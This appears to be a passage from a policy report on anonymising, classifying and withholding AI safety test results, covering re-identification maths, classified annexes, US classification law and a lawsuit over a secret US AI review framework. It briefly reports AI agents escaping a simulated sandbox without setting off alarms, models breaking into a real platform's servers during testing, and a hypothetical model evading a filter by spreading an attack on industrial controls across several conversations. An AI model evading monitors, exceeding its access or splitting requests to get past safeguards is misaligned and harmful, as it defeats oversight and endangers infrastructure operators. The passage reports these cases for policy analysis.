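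AISI used both approaches in a 2 December 2026 report on how hard AI agents are to monitor. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网科技), AISI named Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra but referred to the newest model it had tested only as DERWENT and did not disclose its developer. In the least protected simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm. DERWENT's rate was 32%, and earlier models stayed below 15%. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused to try.

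*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical version of the report, presents findings based on pre-deployment testing. DERWENT may therefore still be unreleased, in which case its code name protects release information. This is a much better reason for a pseudonym than any that applied to the five colours, though it will no longer apply once the model launches.

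### How outsiders work out the names

The code name may not keep DERWENT's developer secret for long. Readers could work out who it is from other facts, which is called re-identification. By October, AISI had access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If DERWENT came from one of these three, a random guess has a one-in-three chance of being right, and the next big launch will make a correct guess more likely.

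Release dates are the most obvious clue. Suppose five fictional developers, including Marlow, each launch one model in the first half of a year:

| Developer | Model | Public release | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norcott | Heron | 14 January | Closed |
| Oakes | Plover | 6 February | Open |
| Marlow | Tern | 20 March | Closed |
| Pell | Dunlin | 28 April | Closed |
| Quarry | Avocet | 11 June | Closed |

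If the tester publishes a chart without names, a point labelled "March" can only be Tern. A point labelled "first quarter" could be Heron, Plover or Tern, and one labelled "first half" could be any of the five. But if the tester also colours the open-weight models differently, the half-year label no longer protects Plover. Several of AISI's charts also mark models as open or closed, or as reasoning or non-reasoning.

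Computer scientists Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed a rule for this problem, called k-anonymity, in 1998 while working on records such as medical data. Each published record must fit at least k candidates. In the example, k is 1 for the monthly label and 5 for the half-year label. To apply the rule, the tester has to consider every clue a reader might combine, including facts that are not in the report.

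Readers could use public test scores to identify an unnamed developer. AISI's 2025 report includes a chart of models from Providers A to F. It shows how often attacks on each model succeeded, next to the model's score on GPQA, a public science benchmark. Developers usually advertise their GPQA scores, so a reader could look for a match. Several of the points belong to the same provider, and a set of scores is more distinctive than a single one. AISI may have run GPQA differently from the developers, which would make matching harder. Readers could have tried a similar approach with the 2024 results, since AISI had used 95 public hacking challenges that anyone could run on the leading models.

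Developers can infer more than other readers because each knows its own results. Suppose the tester reports that the two second-quarter models, Dunlin and Avocet, scored an average of 50%. Pell, which developed Dunlin, knows that its model scored 30%, so Avocet must have scored 70%. The tester should therefore count developers rather than models when it sets k, because five models from one developer give that developer no anonymity. AISI's cheating study covered only two developers, so even without names, each could still have attributed the other's results.

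Even a large k does not hide a model's result if all the candidates share it. If the chart shows that all five models helped to plan a cyberattack, readers know that Tern did, even if they cannot tell which point is Tern. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it has tested. Anyone who knows that AISI tested a particular model's safeguards therefore knows that it found a universal jailbreak for that model. The usual remedy is to require each group to contain different results, but that would mean suppressing a finding because it applies to every model. This would be a mistake in a safety report, since customers need the warning and it does not single out any developer.

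### Subtracting one edition from the next

Averages can reveal a single model's score even when each average covers many models. Suppose a tester reports that ten models solved an average of 42% of its hacking tasks. The next edition adds Tern and reports an average of 45% for eleven models. The first ten scores add up to 420 (10 × 42) and all eleven add up to 495 (11 × 45), so Tern scored 75%.

This works only if the tester has kept the same tasks and the same scores for the first ten models, and if readers know that Tern is the new one. They may easily work that out if Tern was the only major launch between the editions. Both averages would meet a minimum group size of ten, because that rule applies to each edition separately.

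Rounding to the nearest whole number gives limited protection in a small pool. If the tester had rounded both averages this way, the first total could be anywhere from 415 to 425 and the second from 489.5 to 500.5. Tern's score would then be between 64.5% and 85.5%, still far above average. Rounding to the nearest five would give published averages of 40% and 45%, and readers could work out only that Tern scored at least 42.5%. Whole-number rounding works better in a larger pool. With 30 models in one edition and 31 in the next, the added model's score could lie anywhere in a range of up to 61 percentage points.

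Every remedy makes the results less accurate or less current, and the loss is greater when models are improving quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The table uses the faster rate, which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded.

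| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Wider date bands | A half-year label fits five models in the example, where a monthly one fits one | Models six months apart can differ by a factor of about 2.4, and the band treats them alike |
| Minimum group size | Models that would otherwise appear alone or in pairs | The newest and most unusual models disappear until enough others join them |
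| Rounding to the nearest five | Tern's exact score | A three-point rise, from 42% to 45%, looks like five |
| Fixed cohort (the same models in every edition) | The next edition has no added model to subtract | The average tells readers less and less about current models |
| Delay | Release information, and details of flaws that developers have since fixed | After a year, the best models may be almost six times as capable as the report suggests |

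Delaying publication reduces the harm if readers work out which developer a result refers to, but it does not hide the developer's identity. Keeping the cohort of models fixed is the best protection against readers subtracting one published figure from another to find a single developer's result. The tester can limit the drawbacks of a fixed cohort by starting a new one every six months. Each cohort should include models from at least five developers. If too few developers have launched a model in that period, the tester can extend it to a year or acknowledge that it cannot publish a figure without identifying a developer.

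### What anonymity gains and loses

The main argument for anonymity, as for giving developers a veto, is that public embarrassment may stop them cooperating. So far, there is little evidence that naming models has this effect. OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra even though AISI had named OpenAI's models in several reports. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of tests before a release. But the public explanations for that decision concern American policy, not AISI's reports. Developers may still have refused other requests in private because they feared publicity.

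Anonymity could also make both sides more candid. Marlow has less reason to argue over every sentence of a draft that does not name it, and may volunteer failures that the tester would have missed. A bad score is also less likely to lower Marlow's share price. But an anonymous warning that one of five leading models can help to make a virus may harm all five developers. The other four would then want to say publicly that the warning is not about them, and once they had, everyone could identify the fifth. The tester could prevent this by forbidding developers to discuss their results, but then a developer with excellent safeguards could not advertise them.

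Customers lose the most when published results don't name the developer. A hospital choosing between Provider 1 and Provider 2 would want to know which model an expert can jailbreak in 30 minutes. Attackers need the name less, because they can try each model in turn. An expert could check six models for this weakness in three hours, spending half an hour on each, but few hospitals employ anyone who could do the same.

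Anonymity also removes public pressure that might lead developers to improve their safeguards. AISI found that more capable models do not necessarily have stronger safeguards, and that the strength of safeguards seems to depend mostly on the effort and resources developers put into them. A developer can therefore improve a poor result by putting more into its safeguards. Provider 1 has less reason to do so while its customers do not know which company it is, and Provider 2 gets no credit for work that may have been expensive.

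For these reasons, a tester should usually name any model that the public can already use. The tester can give an unreleased model a code name and replace it with the real name at launch. Grouped results and trend lines suit questions about the whole industry. For example, a government planning its cyber defences needs to know how quickly attacks are getting better, but often doesn't need to know which company is ahead.

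### Incident summaries and the aviation comparison

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. From 2027, the office must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out the same kinds of sensitive information that the law lets developers redact from their safety documents. The law does not set a minimum group size for aggregated data or explain how the office should prevent re-identification.

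Aviation has a much older scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 with funding from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send in accounts of dangerous events, including their own mistakes. NASA's analysts remove the names of people and airlines and return the part of the form that identifies the sender. They publish many of the accounts in a searchable database, which gives only the month of each event and a six-hour block for the time. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

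The scheme receives around 100,000 reports a year, so people in aviation evidently trust it. The size of the industry makes that trust easier to earn. The FAA handles about 44,000 flights a day, or roughly 26,000 a month for an average state, and a report that gives only the month and the state could be about any of those 26,000. Including the aircraft type reduces the number of possible flights, but usually leaves many.

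California's report will cover far fewer incidents. Suppose four developers report 12 incidents in a year, and one developer accounts for seven. If the office sorts the incidents by quarter and by three types, it has 12 categories with an average of one incident in each. Broader categories would each contain more incidents, but readers could still identify distinctive events from news coverage. Anyone who remembered OpenAI's account of how its model exploited a real website during an outside test would recognise a similar description in an official summary, even without a date.

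NASA also publishes the make and model of the aircraft, because a fault may affect every plane of that type. This doesn't identify the pilot, since many people fly the same type. Naming an AI model, however, identifies its developer, so California has to remove the detail that customers would find most useful.

Anonymity also serves different purposes in the two schemes. NASA depends on volunteers, who would probably send fewer reports if their employers could read them. SB 53 makes reporting compulsory and allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation, so California should get at least a basic report even without anonymity. Anonymity may still persuade a developer to explain its mistake more fully. But it applies only to the public summary, because the office may pass the original reports to the governor, legislators and other agencies.

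California could reduce the risk of re-identification by giving one total for the year and describing the lessons separately, without dates. If only one or two developers have reported anything, the office should say that a more detailed breakdown would identify them. When a developer has already published its own account of an incident, the office should ask permission to name it, because anonymity would no longer protect the developer and would stop readers from comparing its account with the state's.

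## Classified annexes and classified testing

Leaving out Marlow's name does not help when the finding itself is dangerous. Suppose Tern takes control of a copy of a real naval base's fuel-supply system. The public should know that Tern can carry out this kind of attack, but only the people who protect the base need to know how. The tester can publish an unclassified report and put the details in a classified annex, a separate part that only cleared readers may legally see.

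A fully classified programme has no public report, unlike one that uses a classified annex. The government keeps both the criteria and the results secret, so outsiders cannot tell which models it tested, what counts as a failure, or whether anyone acted on a failure. Since June 2026, the American system for testing cyber capabilities has been closer to this arrangement. Officials have also withheld a document that one of them described as unclassified.

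### What American law allows

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the general rules for classifying national security information. An official may classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. It must also concern one of eight subjects, which include intelligence methods and weaknesses in infrastructure that matters to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Information is Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave.

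The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An American tester that misconfigured a router, as AISI did, could not lawfully classify the mistake to avoid criticism, or classify Tern's poor score to protect Marlow's sales. But these bans depend on the official's motive, which outsiders can rarely prove. A paragraph about a broken test will also often contain something sensitive.

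Officials may also classify a collection of facts that are harmless separately, a practice called classification by compilation. For example, a travel schedule might show that testers visited a naval base, an equipment list might show which controllers they copied, and a score table might show that Tern took control of those controllers. Together, the three documents reveal that Tern could probably cut off the base's fuel. The combination must reveal a new connection that itself meets the ordinary standard for classification. Without that limit, an agency could classify almost any long report on the grounds that its parts might reveal something sensitive when combined.

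The order still appears to be in force. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, accepted that agencies may refuse FOIA requests for information that officials have properly classified under the order. The government relied on the same FOIA exemption in October 2026. Executive Order 14409 uses the word "classified" without setting new rules for classification.

Nuclear weapons have a stricter rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about their design, manufacture or use is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to decide so, unless the government has declassified it. The government holds that this covers information that private citizens work out for themselves. If Tern produced a workable detail of a bomb design, the transcript could be legally restricted even on Marlow's own servers. It is unclear whether the Constitution allows such a restriction.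 In 1979 the government won a temporary order stopping The Progressive magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Marlow and the tester should therefore agree where to run nuclear tests, and who keeps the logs, before testing begins.

### What the developer may know

Apart from nuclear data, Marlow's own knowledge of Tern mostly stays outside the classification system. Giving the NSA a copy of Marlow's internal results does not make the originals classified. The government can classify its own tests and scores, but Marlow's engineers can normally discuss a weakness found in those tests if they also discover it independently. Work that Marlow does under a government contract is an exception, because the government can classify information that a company produces for it. The agreement should therefore state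 which tests, if any, count as contract work.

The government can restrict a model without classifying anything. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the non-profit's lawsuit over the unpublished framework, describes a directive that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued to Anthropic on 12 June under its export-control powers. The directive set a 90-minute deadline, and Anthropic suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June, so for up to 18 days Anthropic could not freely decide who used models it owned.

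A developer might lose access to its own model during a test. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) summarises press reports that the framework restricts company employees' access to a covered model during the 30-day review. The reports came from people briefed on White House meetings, so the actual rule may be narrower. If the rule is as strict as reported, Marlow's engineers could have trouble repairing Tern while the government was finding its weaknesses.

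A more ordinary problem is that employees with clearances may not be able to share a classified finding with the person who has to act on it. Suppose Marlow sends two cleared employees to a classified briefing on exactly how Tern's filter failed, but the engineer who maintains the filter is a Canadian citizen without an American clearance. The employees can ask the engineer to make the filter stricter, but they can't explain which requests it missed.

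Under Executive Order 14409, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In a June letter, Budd (2026) interpreted the order as letting the NSA's director decide when sharing is appropriate. The White House text gives the director "such a determination", which more naturally means deciding whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. If Budd is right, the director both judges Tern and decides whether Marlow may see the judgement.

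The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, found a good way around this problem when it worked with Anthropic. It gave the company a list of warning signs for dangerous nuclear questions. The list was written at a level that Anthropic's technical staff could use, and most of the company's engineers never needed to know the secrets behind it. Anthropic built a filter from the list and in August 2025 reported that it was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

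### How to build an annex

Executive Order 13526 requires officials, where practicable, to use a classified addendum when classified information makes up only a small part of an otherwise unclassified document. The tester should plan for this from the first draft, because separating classified information from a finished report is much harder.

The main text has to make sense to someone who will never see the annex. It should give the result, the number of runs, the conditions, any mistakes and the action readers should take. To check this, a colleague without access to the annex can read the main text and write down its conclusion and biggest weakness. Someone who has read both parts then compares those notes with the annex. If the annex would change the colleague's answer, the tester needs to rewrite the main text.

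Next, the tester marks every paragraph with its classification level, such as U for unclassified or S for Secret. The order requires agencies to show which portions of a classified document are classified. Without these marks, one secret sentence can keep an entire 60-page report restricted. If every paragraph has the same mark, the writer has probably not considered each one separately.

Each item in the annex also needs its own reason and review date. The order requires a date or event for declassification, with a default of ten years if officials cannot determine an earlier one. They can choose up to 25 years, or longer for a few subjects such as human sources. Ten years is far too long for most test results, because the model may be obsolete within a year. An event, such as the Navy replacing a faulty controller, is usually better.

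The tester should then list the annex's readers by name or office. The list might include the people who can fix the problem, an inspector general, two cleared employees from Marlow, and the congressional committees that oversee the programme. Members of Congress can see classified material because of their office, but their staff need clearances. A short list protects the annex better, but it should always include someone who does not work for the testing programme.

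Permission to read an annex does not include permission to discuss it in public. The Justice Department's *Project Priv Surveillance Accountability Inc v ODNI* (2025) summarises a ruling about a letter from Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich, who had to ask the heads of the CIA and the intelligence community for an expedited declassification review of an oversight board's report on the CIA. Cleared readers of an AI annex should therefore have advance permission to make one public statement about whether the annex supports the main text.

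The Pentagon's weapons-testing office is a useful precedent. Congress created the office in 1983 and requires its director to report every year. If the director sends Congress a classified report, he or she must also send an unclassified version. The public versions have described serious problems with named weapons, including the F-35 fighter, although the results embarrassed both the Pentagon and the manufacturer. These reports are good evidence that a government can criticise a company's product in public while keeping the product's military weaknesses secret.

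A public version can also lose content, as when the office moved some details from its report for the 2021 fiscal year to a "controlled unclassified" edition that Congress received but the public did not. AI testers also have less power over the companies they test. A weapons manufacturer cannot easily refuse a test because it needs the Pentagon as a customer, whereas Marlow can withhold its next model from testers.

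### One finding in three versions

Suppose the tester has finished its work on the naval fuel system. It publishes this paragraph when Marlow launches Tern:

> With its safeguards off, Tern took control of our simulated industrial network in four of ten runs, at a median cost of $310. With its safeguards on, it succeeded in one of ten. Nobody defended the network during these attacks. Operators of industrial equipment should check who can send maintenance commands. A classified annex contains three further facts, none of which changes these results.

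Marlow gets a confidential but unclassified supplement that any of its engineers may read:

> In the run that succeeded with safeguards on, our tester split the request across several conversations that each looked like routine maintenance. Marlow's filter judged each conversation separately. We attach 40 practice requests that follow the same pattern but concern the ovens in a fictional bakery. Marlow should check whether its filter can link conversations from the same account.

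Cleared readers also get the annex:

> The network was a copy of the fuel controls at two naval bases. Tern sent the controllers a false maintenance command, which they accept without checking the sender. The Navy will replace the controllers by March 2028. Our tester used five conversations, one hour apart, because a foreign intelligence service did the same last spring. We know this from an intercepted message.

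| Secret in the annex | Reason | Next review | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which bases use the controllers | Reveals a weakness in a military system | When the Navy replaces them, or March 2028 if that comes first | Navy engineers, oversight committees |
| How the controllers fail | Attackers could use the flaw at once | Every six months until there is a fix | As above, plus the manufacturer's cleared staff |
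| The exact pattern and the intercepted message | Reveals an intelligence method | Ten years | Intelligence staff who need it, intelligence committees |

The public gets the success rates, the cost and the absence of defenders, which are what most readers need to judge Tern. Publishing the advice about maintenance commands is more debatable because it hints at the flaw. But engineers have known for decades that many industrial controllers accept commands without checking the sender, so an attacker learns very little from the hint. The advice could also prompt a factory to fix the same weakness.

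Marlow learns that the tester wrote "several conversations" because the exact number and timing could show the foreign service that someone had read its messages. The vaguer wording is also better for Marlow, because a filter for five conversations an hour apart would miss six over a weekend. The bakery examples let engineers practise on the general pattern without handling secret material.

The controllers may also be used outside the Navy, so the tester still has to submit the flaw to the government's process for deciding whether to disclose it. Before publication, a cleared colleague should also read the public version alongside other public documents. If a Navy contract notice mentions replacing fuel controllers by March 2028, the tester may need to describe the network even more generally.

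### The classified benchmark and the withheld framework

The US government could have used a classified annex for its own AI programme. In June, Executive Order 14409 classified the benchmark that the NSA's director applies to models, but left the voluntary framework around it unclassified.

Budd's letter of 26 June cited press reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Wall Street Journal had reported on 9 June that the White House was reining in the centre as national-security concerns grew. CAISI had therefore lost at least part of its public role within about a week of the order, before the new framework existed.

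The framework was due by 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was complete and unclassified, but would not describe its contents. Officials went through it with selected companies the next day.

Press accounts that Protect Democracy collected for its lawsuit give a rough idea of what the framework contains. It covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, although it apparently does not define either condition clearly. The government keeps a model in a high-security environment during the review and logs everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies share the work. These details would help a smaller developer decide whether its next model might qualify, and they would not help an attacker much.

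In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question mattered a great deal to AISI, which had only just regained access to American models.

An official who classifies the framework must give a reason and a declassification date, and may not classify it to hide a mistake. These limits do not apply if the official leaves the framework unclassified and declines to publish it. The public's main remedy is then a FOIA request, and the government has to name an exemption to keep withholding the framework.

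### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy made such a request on 7 August. It asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the programme. It also requested similar records about Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse. It sued on 1 September and asked the court to order a response by the end of the month, because new models were already going through the review.

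The Protect Democracy complaint expressly excludes the classified benchmark and threshold. It argues that Congress cannot oversee rules it has not seen, and that companies outside the programme cannot find out why officials left them out. The public also cannot rule out favouritism. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. The article is part of Protect Democracy's campaign, but concern about favouritism is reasonable when officials choose who gets a valuable product early.

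The first records arrived within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described 132 pages that were almost entirely blank. They showed very little except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The government then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had struck that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October and the list that came with it:

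| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | Classified information; secrecy under another law; internal advice and presidential communications |
| A draft executive order from May that covers the legal authority | 7 | Internal advice and presidential communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | Classified information; secrecy under another law; confidential business information |

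The government withheld all 60 pages and said it could not separate out any part for release. This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only document by document and with the involvement of the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official. If that happened here, the government should be able to say who approved it and when.

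The letter also warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The order's classification levels refer to "serious" and "exceptionally grave" damage, so this wording does not show which level officials think applies to the framework. Officials had shared the framework with private companies. That does not oblige them to publish it, but it makes the warning less convincing.

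The second ground for withholding the framework, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, is probably weaker. The Act protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. It would clearly cover Marlow's report of a software flaw, but much less clearly the government's own rules for testing models. When Protect Democracy sued, the Act was also due to expire on 30 September. The Senate had voted to extend it to 11 December, and the House's defence bill would extend it for ten years. Information that companies shared while the Act was in force keeps its protection after the Act expires.

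The government has a better argument for withholding the names of trusted partners, because it took them from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. It can also reasonably protect legal advice about a draft order. But naming the law that authorises a programme does not reveal the advice behind it, and the government could answer that part of the request in one sentence.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November. A judge can read the seven pages in private and order the government to release any part that is not exempt. This could take months, and several more models may go through the review in that time.

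### What the testing centre still publishes

ABC News's November report that the American testing centre had stopped publishing its research is too broad if taken literally. NIST's list of announcements since the halt includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a joint assessment with AISI. In July the two institutes reported that the safeguards on another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

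The centre has also published advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing. A draft guide to measuring uplift, or how much AI improves people's performance at a task, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks it developed through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

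The list shows no assessment of an American developer's model since the halt. The instruction most likely covers results on American models, or results that developers supply in confidence. Testing a Chinese open-weight model needs no confidentiality agreement and reveals no release information. Publishing its weaknesses also suits American policy. The instruction's wording is not public, so this is an inference from what has been published.

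The halt may have changed less than it seems, because CAISI had barely published its own findings on American models in the previous 18 months. NIST's list appears to include no report on a named American model between the December 2024 report on OpenAI's o1 and June 2026. CAISI was already sending its findings on American models to the companies, which decided how much to publish.

Even the reports on Chinese models have become less complete. In a letter of 13 August, published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in these models. The administration had told the centre in its AI Action Plan to study this and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the change by 1 September.

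As a result, readers can learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models from the US government, but they have to rely on American developers, AISI or private testers for similar information about American models. A hospital that sees only the warnings about Chinese models might conclude that American models are safer. That may be true, but the centre's publications since June cannot show it.

### Whether an annex would have satisfied both sides

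The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. If Marlow knew that the threshold was 50% on a particular set of tasks, it could train Tern to score 49% and avoid the review. It could also train Tern on the answers. An attacker could use the tasks to learn what current models do well, especially if the testers had based them on weaknesses in real American networks. A foreign government could infer from them which attacks worried the NSA most.

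These reasons do not apply equally to the rest of the programme:

| Material | Main reason for secrecy | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks and exact threshold | Developers could train for the test and attackers could copy the tasks | Annex, with a general description in the main text |
| Review procedure and definitions | Weak, unless they describe real security systems | Main text |
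| Trusted partners | Names may reveal a developer's customers | Criteria in the main text; names in the annex |
| Results on a released American model | Some methods and targets are sensitive | Main text with an annex |
| Results on an unreleased model | Release information | Annex until launch or a fixed date |
| Propaganda findings on Chinese models | Hard to identify | Main text |
| Legal authority | Lawyers' advice may be privileged | Name of the law in the main text |

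This arrangement would have given Budd most of what he asked for, since he wanted CAISI's research published as far as possible, not necessarily in full. AISI's December report on the two Astra models shows that a tester can publish success rates, costs and its own mistakes without giving attackers instructions for an attack.

Khanna would have received the missing findings on propaganda, which need little or no classification. An annex would not have answered the letter's questions about why CAISI had lost two directors in four months, or why the department had deleted details of its agreements with developers.

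Protect Democracy's request was also compatible with a classified annex, since it did not ask for the benchmark. Protect Democracy contrasted the government's silence with OpenAI's response to a July incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and independent evaluators published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy pointed out that outside researchers could not tell whether the government's framework tested for this kind of behaviour. The government could have told them in one sentence of a public version of the framework.

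An annex would have done much less to address the Federation of American Scientists' objection to the NSA's double role. If the NSA chose poor tasks, the public text would repeat the mistake and the annex would hide the evidence. The federation proposes outside assessors, who could catch such a mistake, and compares the process to FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services. The assessors would add time and cost, but the research centres the federation has in mind already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their verdict could appear in the main text even if their reasons had to stay in the annex.

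An annex's usefulness also depends on who writes the main text. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials had asked staff at the American testing centre to report informally to a White House office. Closer supervision could help the agencies coordinate, but it could also let political staff decide which results count as sensitive. A career official should first decide whether each paragraph is sensitive, and an inspector general should be able to see any later changes.

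Private audits may not fill the gap. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes a "morally binding" agreement that the heads of several large AI companies signed with President Trump in September. The companies agreed to work with outside auditors, but they can apparently choose the auditors and do not have to publish the findings.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme that includes classified tests. Developers that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

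A law like this would remove the strongest argument for accommodating developers' wish for secrecy, because they could no longer opt out of testing. Like the rule for the Pentagon's weapons testers, it should also require an unclassified version of every classified report. For AI, the law would need to set a deadline for publishing reports on models that never launch, such as those the administration has reportedly pulled back.
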